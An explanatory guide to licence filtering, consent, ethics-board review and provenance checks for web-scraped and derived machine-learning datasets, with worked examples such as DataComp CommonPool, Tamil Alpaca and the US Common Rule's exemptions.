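# Licensed and Consented Data in Deep-Learning Research: Licence Filtering, Ethics Review and Provenance Checks

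## What "licensed, consented and approved" means for web data

Machine-learning papers that use images or text from the web often state that all the data carry permissive licences and that an ethics board approved the study. With a permissive licence, a copyright owner lets anyone copy, change and share a work in return for little more than credit. An ethics board is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that reviews research on people; in the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB). The data are often web-scraped, meaning that software copied them from websites, usually without any contact with the people who made the material or appear in it.

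The part of the sentence about licences concerns the copyright owner of each picture or text, and the part about approval means that a committee reviewed the research team's plan and let it go ahead. Neither part covers whether the person in a photograph consented to be in the dataset, so a team can truthfully write the sentence without having asked that person.

*Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026), which works with pictures of faces, reports in its ethics statement that an IRB approved the data collection and that the researchers reviewed and followed the licence of every dataset they used. Both are real precautions, but the statement does not report whether the people pictured agreed to the collection or use of their images.

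The code of ethics of NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, has separate entries for research with human participants, consent and copyright. Researchers who interact directly with people must follow their institution's review process. Those who build a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. Everyone must respect the terms of any dataset that has a defined licence. A paper can meet one of these requirements when another does not apply to it. In its conference checklist, *HackerSignal* (2026), a collection of public material on computer security threats, answers yes to the question on licences and explains, in response to the question on institutional review board (IRB) approval, that the researchers' institution did not class the work as research on human subjects under its guidelines.

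### How a web-scraped dataset comes into being

DataComp CommonPool is a good example because its makers documented each stage of building it. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a shared pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs on which other researchers could test ways of filtering training data.

The raw material came from the web archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that uses software to collect web pages and publishes the results. Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion distinct pairs of image addresses and alt-text from its 2014 to 2022 snapshots. Alt-text is the short description that a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion, because many links were dead and some servers slowed or refused the requests.

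Automatic classifiers then removed about 19% of the pairs for sexual or abusive content, which left 13.6 billion. Removing near-copies of images in standard test sets reduced the pool to 13.1 billion, and the final 12.8 billion were a random sample of those. A face detector marked the faces it found so software could blur them. No step in this pipeline checked who owned an image or on what terms it could be used.

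Gadre and colleagues released a table of image URLs and captions, with some computed data about each item, but not the images themselves. To get the images, a user runs a script that downloads each one from its URL, if it is still available. The script blurs the marked faces by default, though Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that a user can switch the blurring off. The user's copy also differs from the dataset its makers saw, because some images are no longer online. When Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool for *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, 9.8 million of its 12.8 million images, about 77%, were still available. Finally, the user trains a model on the image-caption pairs. CommonPool has many possible users, since Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets.

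Text datasets usually contain the text itself. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), for instance, contains eight terabytes of documents from 30 sources. Some image datasets include the files too. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) contains 103.8 million image-caption pairs, including the pictures themselves. Curators who distribute files are distributing copies of other people's work, so they need permission or a legal exception. If they distribute only addresses, the users do the later copying, and Lee and colleagues conclude that each user must then abide by the terms of every site the script visits. Similarly, according to the page from which DataComp distributes its table, the table is under a Creative Commons licence, the images "are under their own copyrights", and the user assumes all risks.

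CommonPool has a permissive licence, but it is a collection licence, which covers the compiled list and not the works in it. The same is true of much web text. Kandpal and colleagues observe that several large text corpora carry the ODC-By licence, which by its own definition does not extend to the individual documents.

### Who stands behind one photograph

Suppose a private clinic hires a freelance photographer, who takes a picture of a nurse bandaging a patient's hand. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the photographer will usually own the copyright. The clinic's marketing agency uploads the picture to the clinic's website with alt-text that names both people. A hosting company stores the page, and a content delivery network, which keeps copies of files so that they load quickly, stores the image. Common Crawl archives the page. A research group, the dataset's curator, puts the image's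 address and alt-text into a URL table. Two years later, a doctoral student in another country, the dataset's user, downloads the image and trains a model on it.

Only the photographer can license the picture. The agency that uploaded it may have a licence to use it on one website but no right to pass it on. The hosting company sets the terms on which automated programs may visit. The nurse and the patient own nothing in the picture, but their faces, their names and in one case a medical treatment end up in the table. Hong and colleagues stress that the person shown may neither know of the upload nor have agreed to it.

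Researchers sometimes merge these roles because they are hard to separate. Lee and colleagues found that tracing ownership on the internet is extremely difficult, so they treat whoever places an image on a web page as its owner and assume that this person has respected the copyright. That is reasonable for a statistical study, but a team that wants to describe its data as "permissively licensed" would be assuming what it needs to show, since people often repost pictures that are not theirs.

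The separation affects the people shown in the images. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the curators host none of them. The reply was correct that a URL table holds no images, but it sent the person to a company they may never have dealt with.

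At the other end is a dataset like *TECCI* (2026), a set of pictures for testing image editing. One of its authors took all the photographs, owns them and released them under a Creative Commons licence. There are no close-ups of people, and the team removed car number plates by hand. Because the photographer, uploader and curator are all on one team and few other people appear in the pictures, the usual sentence about licences is easy to write and believe.

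### Copyright and the main licences

Copyright gives the creator of an original work the exclusive right, with some exceptions, to copy it, distribute it and make new versions of it. It applies automatically once the work exists in some fixed form, such as a file, with no need for registration or a © sign. By default, then, others may not freely reuse a picture on a website that has no licence statement.

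A work in the public domain has no copyright. According to Kandpal and colleagues, a work is in the public domain if its copyright has expired, the law never protected it (as with documents by US federal employees), or the owner gave up the rights. Reusing any other work requires a licence or a legal exception. Most open datasets rely on a few standard licences. Those whose names begin with CC come from Creative Commons, an organisation that writes licences for pictures, text and other creative work, while MIT and Apache 2.0 began as software licences.

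| Licence | What it permits | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Any use; the owner gives up all rights as far as the law allows | Nothing |
| CC BY | Copying, changing and sharing, also commercially | Credit to the creator, a link to the licence, a note of any changes |
| CC BY-SA | The same uses as CC BY | Credit; anyone who shares an adapted version must put it under the same or a compatible licence |
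| CC BY-NC | Copying, changing and sharing for non-commercial purposes | Credit; no commercial use |
| CC BY-ND | Copying and sharing the work unchanged, also commercially | Credit; no sharing of changed versions |
| MIT | Using, changing, sharing and selling | Copies must keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | The same uses as MIT, with an express licence to the contributors' patents | Copies must keep the notices and include the licence text; changed files must be marked as changed |

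The letters combine, as in CC BY-NC-SA. Kandpal and colleagues follow a published standard, the Open Definition, under which a licence is open only if it allows people to use, change and share the work for any purpose. That includes CC BY-SA and excludes every NC and ND variant. "Permissive" is narrower still and excludes CC BY-SA, because that licence restricts how people can license what they make from the work.

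A dataset built from licensed sources must keep to their licence conditions. *Open-fMIND* (2026), a corpus of brain scans, draws on 322 source datasets. Most are CC0 or the equivalent, but derivatives of three must stay under CC BY-SA, derivatives of one may not be used commercially, and 30 state no licence. The team treats those 30 as CC0, relying on the repository's terms for uploads. *MIDAL* (2026), a set of mathematical images with descriptions, uses CC BY-NC-SA for the whole collection to comply with the licences of its sources. One of its sources, the textbook publisher OpenStax, also requires prior permission to train language models on its books, which a licence label would not have shown. The team obtained that permission before starting.

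It is less clear whether the conditions on training data also apply to the trained model. Kandpal and colleagues find it easy to give credit when they redistribute a text, but consider it an open research problem to credit the texts that influenced a model's answer. They also acknowledge that owners who chose an open licence may never have considered that their work could be used to train language models.

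### Consent, ethics approval and provenance

Consent is a person's agreement to a stated use of their data, given with the relevant information and open to withdrawal. It protects the person shown or described, and a copyright licence cannot replace it. The current version of the CC BY licence, for example, does not cover privacy or publicity rights. (Lee and colleagues use "data consent" differently, for the permission of owners and websites.) *MICo-150K* (2025), a dataset for combining several images into one, took its celebrity portraits from a dataset whose licence permits research, but does not redistribute them because of the celebrities' privacy and their right to control the use of their likeness. *DeepImageSearch* (2026), which groups photographs by the faces in them, has a weaker argument in its ethics section, that Flickr users uploaded the photographs and agreed to share them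 under Creative Commons licences. Those users could agree only for themselves, not for the friends and strangers in their pictures. Asking contributors directly does not fully solve this problem. For *Donate or Create?* (2025), researchers told every participant how they would use the social media posts that participants gave them, but still restricted access to two of the resulting datasets, partly because the posts might contain information about people outside the study.

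Ethics review is a committee's judgement on whether researchers may proceed, given the risks to the people they study. Approval does not mean that those people consented, because a board may decide that researchers need not ask them. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) uses datasets of both kinds. Stanford Hospital's board approved CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, and waived individual consent for the de-identified images. BCN20000, a collection of skin images from a hospital in Barcelona, had ethics approval, and every participant gave informed consent. A later paper could correctly write "with ethics approval" about either dataset. Approval may also cover only some of the people involved. In *VADB* (2025), a database of videos with ratings of their visual quality, it covers the work of the annotators who rated the videos, but not the people who appear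 in them.

An item's provenance is where it came from, when, under what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. A provenance record mainly protects the dataset's users, who would otherwise have to take the curator's word. It also helps owners check whether others have respected a licence, and helps people shown in a picture get it found and removed. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, has a written policy for each source that records how the team may collect from it. CommonPool lost part of this history during extraction. Lee and colleagues explain that the procedure keeps the address of the image file but drops the address of the page on which it appeared, where a photographer's name or licence would normally be.

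Not every item needs all of this. A photograph of an empty beach raises no question of consent, and a portrait from 1870 needs no licence. Problems arise when a team offers one kind of permission as evidence of another. This happens easily in datasheets, the standard questionnaires that curators of large image datasets fill in. Asked whether the people in CommonPool consented to the collection and use of their data, Gadre and colleagues answered that their tools respect robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated programs which pages they may fetch, and that they blur detected faces, though later audits found that the blurring missed a great many. But robots.txt records the wishes of the website, not those of the people in its images.

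Aubin and colleagues were franker about MONET and said they had not collected consent. They explained that the images had entered the source datasets under CC BY, MIT or equivalent permissive terms. This is doubtful even as a statement about copyright. About 62% of MONET's images come from LAION and COYO, two collections drawn from Common Crawl, and the compilers of each collection applied the CC BY licence listed for it. Neither the photographers nor the people in the photographs had any part in that decision. Aubin and colleagues warn that their filtering is no "legal clearance" and leave users to check the terms of the sources.

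## Tracing where a dataset came from

Mistakes like MONET's CC BY labels spread because other people reuse a dataset and trust its label, and after a few rounds nobody remembers that the first compiler never owned the material. A research team can usually discover this before downloading anything by tracing the dataset back to the people who made its contents.

### Checking a dataset before downloading it

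Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked with legal experts to develop a provenance check for *The Data Provenance Initiative*, an audit of the text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning (training an existing language model further on examples of the behaviour they want). The steps below follow theirs, but spell out the questions about upstream sources and ownership for web-scraped data.

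1. List the upstream datasets. Read the paper, the dataset's page on its hosting site and the code that builds it, and write down every dataset, website and AI model that supplied material. Do the same for each of those, until the list reaches the people who wrote the texts or took the pictures, or until the trail stops.
2. Find the licence text. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets and models, the licence label is a field that the uploader fills in. Look for the licence itself, or for a statement by the dataset's makers that links to it, and save a copy.
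3. Check what the licence covers. In a code repository on GitHub, a licence file may concern only the code. Mahari and colleagues accepted a licence only if the dataset's makers had attached it to the data, for instance by setting the Hugging Face label themselves or by linking a licence for the dataset in their paper.
4. Establish who granted the licence and whether they could. People can license what they made themselves, or what an owner has allowed them to pass on. If the licensor is a university laboratory and the content is news photographs, the team needs a document that connects the two.
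5. If several licences apply, follow the strictest one on each point. Mahari and colleagues did this separately for commercial use, credit and share-alike conditions (the SA in CC BY-SA).

Provenance checks often find no licence, and researchers disagree about what to do then. Mahari and colleagues argue that makers who attached no licence have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the dataset as usable, even commercially, depending on the country and their appetite for risk. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite position, that without a licence the owner keeps all rights. Their view fits copyright's default rule better, and a team that relies on a legal exception instead of a licence cannot describe the data as "permissively licensed".

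Even careful readers cannot always trace where a dataset came from. For *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) read 238 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023. In 136 of them, the researchers had taken existing data from elsewhere, and many described this with words like "collecting" or "exporting", which don't show whether they scraped a site, used its official interface or received a file. For 36 papers, Wu and colleagues could find no licence in the paper, in its supplement or on the hosting site.

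They also found teams that were open about not owning all their data. One group put no licence on its dataset because it had gathered the images from Flickr and other sites and could not identify the individual owners. Another licensed the videos it had from the company Kuaishou, on the advice of the company's lawyers, but stated that it could not license those from YouTube. By contrast, MineDojo, a collection of material about the game Minecraft, applied new licences to the whole collection, although one source, the Minecraft Wiki, was under CC BY-SA.

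### What to write down

A team that has done this work should store the result with the data, item by item where it can. A usable provenance record has these fields:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Source page | The address of the page on which the work appeared, as well as the address of the file |
| Host | The website or archive that supplied the copy, and the uploader's name if the page gives one |
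| Date | The day of the download, and the archive snapshot if the copy came from an archive |
| Stated licence | Its exact name and version, who stated it, and where |
| Saved evidence | A stored copy of the page or licence file, or the owner's e-mail giving permission |
| File hash | A short code that software computes from the file's contents and that changes if the file changes |
| Upstream datasets | The name, version and licence of every dataset through which the item passed |
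| Changes made | Cropping, blurring, translation or new captions, with the name and version of any model that made them |

The photographer of the nurse in the previous section was probably credited on the clinic's page. A URL table doesn't record that page's address, and the clinic may have redesigned its site by the time somebody asks. A saved copy of the page would show whether it credited the photographer. If the clinic replaced the picture at the same address, comparing hashes would reveal that a user had downloaded a different file from the one the curator checked. An ordinary hash also changes when a server merely recompresses the picture, so a mismatch is a reason to look but doesn't prove that someone swapped the image.

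Large datasets usually keep a partial record of where their data came from. FineWeb, a corpus of English web text that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, stores each text with its page address, crawl date and the location of the archived copy, so anyone can return to the page as it was, but it has no field for a licence. *Morphology Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition* (Murugan, 2026), a project on language models for Tamil, publishes identifiers, hashes and scripts in place of texts whose licences do not permit their release, so that others can rebuild the collection from the original sources.

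### Datasheets and machine-readable formats

The usual way to publish this information is a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for a datasheet to answer, covering why the makers built a dataset, what is in it, how they collected and processed it, what others should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. Wu and colleagues found that 48% of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 had a datasheet, as did 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023. The answers are prose that a person has to read, and a model developer who combines hundreds of datasets will not read all their datasheets.

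Several formats now put the same facts into files that software can search. Mahari and colleagues offer a tool that generates a Data Provenance Card, a structured summary of the sources, licences, creators and languages of the datasets a developer selects. Croissant, which Hugging Face provides for FineWeb and other datasets, describes a dataset's files, fields and licence in a standard vocabulary. Two more formats come from the software industry, where a "bill of materials" lists every component of a program with its licence. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, both have versions for AI that can describe the whole path from dataset to model to application. According to Jewitt and colleagues, no tool fills in these forms automatically. Somebody still has to do the desk check, and if that person copies a wrong label from the hosting site,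 the structured file spreads the error faster.

### The collection licence trap

A dataset's licence label can be accurate and still mislead readers about the rights in its contents. FineWeb and the Allen Institute for AI's text corpus Dolma both carry the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), and Hugging Face describes the FineWeb datasets as released under a permissive licence. But as Kandpal and colleagues pointed out, ODC-By covers only the database. Its preamble, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *ODC Attribution License (ODC-By)*, states that the contents may be subject to other rights, including privacy and data protection rights.

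One FineWeb record, for example, is a description of a peanut butter crème brûlée from the recipe site allrecipes.co.uk. Hugging Face releases FineWeb under ODC-By, which lets anyone copy and reuse the collection. The licence gives no permission for the description itself, which belongs to its writer or to the site. The licence can be valid for the database without settling whether training on the text is lawful. A user in a Hugging Face discussion was right that it leaves the training question open, but went too far in saying that it was probably void because the corpus contains so much copyrighted text.

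CommonPool's CC BY licence can mislead in the same way, because it applies to the URL table. HPLT, a European project that publishes web text in many languages, avoids the confusion by stating in its licence that it owns none of the text and puts only the packaging under CC0 (HPLT, 2023). A paper can describe any of these datasets accurately by covering both the collection and its documents, as in "the collection is under ODC-By; we did not establish licences for the individual documents". The Common Pile aimed to make the stronger statement about every document, so it had to reject sources whose labels could not be trusted.

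### Licence laundering

A collection licence misleads people who do not read it. Licence laundering goes further, because someone redistributes a work under a licence that its owner never gave, though not necessarily with bad intent. Jewitt and colleagues describe two ways this happens: a work with no stated licence can acquire one when it is redistributed, or a work with one kind of licence can reappear under another, usually looser, kind.

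Books3, a set of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated with an MIT licence label, although no author or publisher had agreed to it. A Danish rights organisation forced the set's withdrawal in 2023, but by then developers had trained well-known models on it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held that training on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The source of a copy can therefore matter legally to a research team even where the training itself is allowed.

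To see how common laundering is, Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model trained on it, to an application on GitHub that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still had one in 88.8% of cases. Of the 15,678 chains that began with a dataset under share-alike terms, only 739 (4.7%) ended in an application that still carried them. These figures are counts of licence labels. Whether a share-alike condition on training text binds the model is an open question, so the figures are better evidence that licence information is lost than that the law is broken.

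A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model declared a licence but its dataset did not. ImageNet-1K, an image collection used to train many vision models, declares no licence, yet 208 of the 243 models linked to it do. A desk check of the few old, famous datasets at the bottom of a team's list will therefore catch much of the problem.

### How far to trust the hosting site

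Mahari and colleagues compared the licence labels on hosting sites with what the datasets' makers had stated. They chose 44 popular collections of fine-tuning text, containing 1,858 datasets, and traced each dataset's licence by hand. GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to their code and data) for 70%, and Hugging Face for 69%. After the manual search, about 30% remained without one. The table compares the licences found by hand with the Hugging Face labels.

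| What the annotators found | Datasets | Hugging Face label: commercial use allowed | No licence listed | Non-commercial or academic use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| No licence for the data | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Non-commercial use only | 352 | 113 | 152 | 87 |
| Academic use only | 80 | 9 | 65 | 6 |

The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reports licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. The annotators changed the licence category of 46% to 65% of the datasets, depending on the site, but most of those changes filled in a missing category, so the second figure does not mean that half of all stated licences are wrong.

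Hugging Face's licence labels can mislead someone who filters by them. It listed 462 datasets as open to commercial use, but the annotators agreed about only 176 (third column of the table). They found no licence that applied to the data for 164, and the other 122 were for non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues suspect that uploaders often mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

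The audit covers only fine-tuning text as it stood in 2023, and its counts include repeats because some datasets belong to several collections. The annotators also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which makes some labels look looser than a lawyer might find them. Above all, they recorded what dataset makers stated and assumed that the makers owned what they licensed. The error rates therefore don't cover step 4 of the desk check, and the true rates for web-scraped data are probably higher.

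### Permissive washing

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, asked the narrower question of whether datasets with a permissive label include the documents that the licence requires. For the MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause software licences, these are the licence text and the copyright notice. "Permissive washing" is their term for labelling something as free to use while leaving those documents out. It differs from laundering because the owner may well have chosen the label.

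The study began with the metadata of 1,922,385 models that Hugging Face hosted in August 2025. Only 7.1% named their training datasets, so most could not be checked this way. The researchers then dropped unpopular models and confirmed from program code that applications loaded the rest, which left 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In 28,724 of these chains, containing 1,015 datasets, the dataset, model and application each had one of the three permissive labels.

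To find licence text, they collected files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE, COPYRIGHT and README and ran them through ScanCode, a program that compares files with more than 32,000 known licence texts and variants. They counted a text as present if at least 90% of a full licence matched. Of the 1,015 permissively labelled datasets, only 36 contained the licence text (96.5% lacked it), and only 23 had both the text and a notice naming the owner. Among applications on GitHub, where including a licence file is a long-standing practice, 74.2% had both. To check whether selecting files by name had missed licences, they also scanned every file in a sample of 1,089 repositories. The selection had missed the licences in 6.4% of all repositories but in only 1.4% of the datasets, so it cannot explain why so few datasets had licence text.

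The team then looked at whether models kept the notices of the few datasets that were in order. Of 58 links from such a dataset to a model, 16 preserved the notice. The paper's abstract reports this as 27.59%, which is more precise than a sample of 58 links justifies. The method required the same wording, apart from punctuation and capitals, so a model page that credited the dataset in other words counted as a failure.

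Jewitt and colleagues, who point out that they are not lawyers, argue that reuse without the required documents may fall outside the licence, so that ordinary copyright applies. Courts have enforced such conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American court treated the terms of an open-source licence as conditions of the permission itself. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 ruling in Milan that a distributor who breached a BSD licence lost its protection.

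But those disputes concerned people who passed on software without meeting the licence conditions. An owner who labels their own dataset "MIT" but forgets the licence file has still publicly permitted reuse, and would find it hard to sue someone who relied on that. Some licences also don't require a local copy of their text. Open Knowledge's instructions for the *Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By)* allow a link to the licence instead, and a link also satisfies CC BY. The permissive-washing study left out Creative Commons licences because they work differently.

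A missing LICENSE file probably does not cancel the owner's permission, but it weakens the proof of that permission and leaves later users with no notice to preserve. A team can easily fix this by asking the owner to add the file, then saving the reply and a dated copy of the page. If the uploader is not the owner, adding a LICENSE file does not supply the owner's permission.

### One lineage, step by step

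The Tamil Alpaca dataset is an ordinary example of what the check finds. It appears in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, a report on a Tamil language model by Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), who were unusually open about their sources. They admitted a dataset to the main corpus if it was on Hugging Face under an open licence, however its publisher had obtained the text. Previously, they had reviewed every source.

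The card for Tamil Alpaca gives its licence as GPL-3.0, a software licence that permits commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Judged by this label alone, the dataset passes the rule.

One step up the list is the English original, Stanford Alpaca, a set of instructions with model answers. Translating it was a popular shortcut. *Tamil-Llama* (2023), for example, used a translation of all 52,000 instructions for another Tamil model. Stanford's data are under the non-commercial licence CC BY-NC 4.0, and Kumaresan and colleagues note that its makers asked for models trained on it to be used only for research. A translation is an adaptation, so the translator can license their own contribution but cannot lift restrictions on the original. If the Stanford licence is valid, the GPL label therefore grants more rights than the translator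 had to give.

*ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, reports that Stanford's researchers generated the data with OpenAI's model text-davinci-003, under terms that prohibit using its output to develop competing models. The complete lineage therefore has three sets of terms, but the dataset's label gives only the last, which is also the loosest.

The Tamil Alpaca text went into the final stage of Agaram's pretraining, and the team released the model under Apache 2.0. They argue that a model trained on a dataset is not a copy or an adaptation of it, though they concede "that is a position, not a settled legal question". They name the restricted material in a NOTICE file so that users can judge for themselves, and are seeking legal advice. This is a defensible way to publish a model, but the team could not truthfully write "we trained only on permissively licensed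 data" unless they had obtained permission from Stanford or left the dataset out, a small loss from a corpus of 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Text that other models wrote

About 12% of the datasets in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit had annotations from OpenAI's models, so the last step in the Alpaca lineage is common. The legal status of that step is unsettled for two separate reasons.

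The first is copyright. American law requires a human author, so text that a model produced on its own may belong to nobody. In that case, a CC BY-NC licence would cover little beyond what people added, such as their edits or their selection of examples. This would weaken Alpaca's non-commercial restriction, which is the reason the Tamil label looks wrong.

The second is contract. OpenAI's terms bind the customer who accepted them, but Mahari and colleagues note that it is disputed whether they also bind someone who only downloads a dataset the customer published. They add that a company might try other claims against such a person, such as unfair competition. But Jewitt and colleagues cite Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile.

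The terms of tools used to convert data can also restrict its use. Much printed Tamil exists only as scans, and Kumaresan and colleagues used two services to turn page images into text. One service's licence treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative of the tool, and the other's terms forbid training on its output without written permission. The resulting text makes up less than 1% of the data in each stage of pretraining. The team asked both providers for permission, but neither had granted it by 26 October 2026. The team acknowledges that arguing a model is not a copy of its dataset does not help here, because the restriction comes from an agreement to use the service.

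Until courts settle these questions, the provenance record should show which model and version wrote or converted a text, who ran it, and what terms applied at the time. Murugan labels generated Tamil in this way and adds that nobody should present it as the work of native writers. A team that wants a safe licence statement can generate text with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, after checking that the model's licence permits training on its output.

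### What an outsider can verify

Tracing a dataset's sources is easier for the people who hold the data than for anyone else, though public disclosure rules narrow that gap somewhat. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template of July 2025 calls for the names of large public datasets, a description of other sources such as licensed, user-supplied and model-generated data, and a list of the web domains from which the company scraped the most content. For large companies, that list covers the top 10% of domains by volume. California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets since January 2026.

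A photographer can learn from such a summary that a company used a particular public dataset, which they can search if it is still available, or scraped heavily from a site that hosts their work. A small portfolio site is unlikely to be among the top domains listed. The summary does not show whether a particular picture was in the training data, what licence the company believed it had, or what evidence the company kept. The European duty applies to providers of models, so a university group that publishes only a dataset need not write a summary.

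Checking single items requires access to the training data. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a tool that takes a code fragment from a language model and searches the training data for likely originals. It picks the 100 most similar files, compares them closely with the fragment, and can return the authors and licences stored with them. The researchers tested it on a sample of an open code collection. They state that it works only where developers make their training data accessible, and warn that a close match does not prove that the model had memorised the file.

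## Taking the project through ethics review

Once a team has traced its data, it should describe the project to an ethics board before downloading anything. In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies have adopted. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a living person becomes a human subject when a researcher obtains identifiable private information about them. Downloading data can therefore make people human subjects before anyone trains a model. Federally supported research that needs a board's approval may not begin until the funder has received the institution's certification of that approval.

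Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule's requirements. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that only a board, not the researchers themselves, can declare a project exempt. The paragraph they cite gives boards authority over the research that the rule covers and over a few exempt categories that need a limited review, but it doesn't specify who decides that a project is exempt. Universities usually set their own policies on this, and many require researchers to submit a request.

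### What to put in the application

NUNM's *Secondary Data Projects* (2015), a guide from the National University of Natural Medicine written for an earlier version of the rule, requires an exemption request even for public data. Applicants must describe the dataset, its availability and the data they will access. For web data, a board needs somewhat more:

1. Purpose. State what the data are for, who may use them and which uses the team rules out. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, recommend writing this before collection, because researchers can fit a datasheet written afterwards to whatever they happened to collect.
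2. Source and access. Name the websites and upstream datasets, and explain whether anyone can open them or whether a visitor needs an account, a payment or a moderator's permission. The provenance record should already contain most of this.
3. Contents. List what the team will take, such as captions, usernames or locations, and whether children or patients are likely to appear.
4. Identifiers. Describe which names or codes the team will store and whether it will combine datasets. UMBC's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* tells researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, to contact its compliance office if merging public datasets may make people easier to identify.
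5. Contact. Include every exchange with people, including volunteers and paid annotators.
6. Storage and release. Explain who will have access, whether the team will publish the data or only a model, and how a person can ask for removal.

A scraping project often changes after it starts, for example when a team adds a website or decides to publish files it meant to keep private. Under the Common Rule, boards must have procedures to ensure that researchers report changes to approved research and wait for approval before making them. A team with an exemption should also consult its board about changes, since a change can take the project outside the exempt category.

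### The Common Rule's questions in order

1. Is it research? The rule covers systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which includes most work intended for a scientific paper. Pratt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*, a training session at the University of California San Diego, gives the example of a chatbot that teaches French. Building one that works only for its maker is probably not research, but building one that could help anyone learn probably is. The rule leaves out journalism, biography and history that focus on the particular people they describe.
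2. Does the team learn about people by interacting with them? Any communication counts as interaction. So does an intervention, such as changing the room in which someone works. The information must also be about the person. Pratt is unsure whether a survey of farm workers about their farm's use of antibiotics meets this condition, since it may be about the farm.
3. If there is no interaction, does the team obtain, use, study, analyse or generate identifiable private information? Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily find out whom it concerns. If the team neither interacts with people nor handles such information, the project has no human subjects and the Common Rule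 does not apply.
4. Does an exemption apply? There are eight categories. The important one for web data is 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), whose heading is "Secondary research for which consent is not required". The preamble to the rule, which HHS quotes, describes secondary research as the reuse of information that somebody collected for another activity.
5. If no exemption applies, which kind of review does the project need? Research with minimal risk that fits a list of categories can have expedited review, in which the board's chair or one experienced member may approve a project but not reject it. Other projects go to a meeting of the full board. Pratt's example for the full board is a study in which AI guides a blindfolded person through busy streets.

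The exemption for secondary research has four alternative conditions, and a project needs to meet only one:

| Paragraph | Condition |
|---|---|
| (d)(4)(i) | The identifiable private information is publicly available |
| (d)(4)(ii) | The researcher records the information so that nobody can readily identify the people, does not contact them and does not re-identify them |
| (d)(4)(iii) | The research uses health information in ways that the US health privacy rules already regulate |
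| (d)(4)(iv) | A federal agency, or someone acting for it, reuses government data under federal privacy laws |

Paragraph (i) does not restrict what researchers do with the information afterwards, so a team relying on it may store names, which paragraph (ii) does not allow. The exemption also applies to information about children.

If the board decided that the project did not involve human subjects or was exempt, the paper should report that decision and name the board and any exemption category. "Approved by our IRB" would suggest that the board had weighed the risks and considered consent, which it doesn't have to do for research exempt under (d)(4).

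### Four projects

| Project | Contact with people | Identifiable private information | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on openly licensed books and code | None | Usually none | Not human subjects research |
| Training on scraped photographs with faces | None | In some pictures | Not human subjects research, or exempt under (d)(4)(i) |
| Studying forum posts with usernames | None, if the team only reads | Depends on the forum | Exempt if the forum is public; otherwise exempt only if the team records no identifiers |
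| Photographing volunteers | Yes | Contact is enough | Expedited review, with informed consent |

People who publish a book or post code expect others to read it, so their names on the work are not private information. The licence does not affect this result, since a novel under full copyright is no more private than one under CC BY. The rule also covers only living people, and many authors of older books are dead. The result could change if a code repository contains something that nobody meant to publish, such as a list of patients, so the team should tell the board how it will look for such files.

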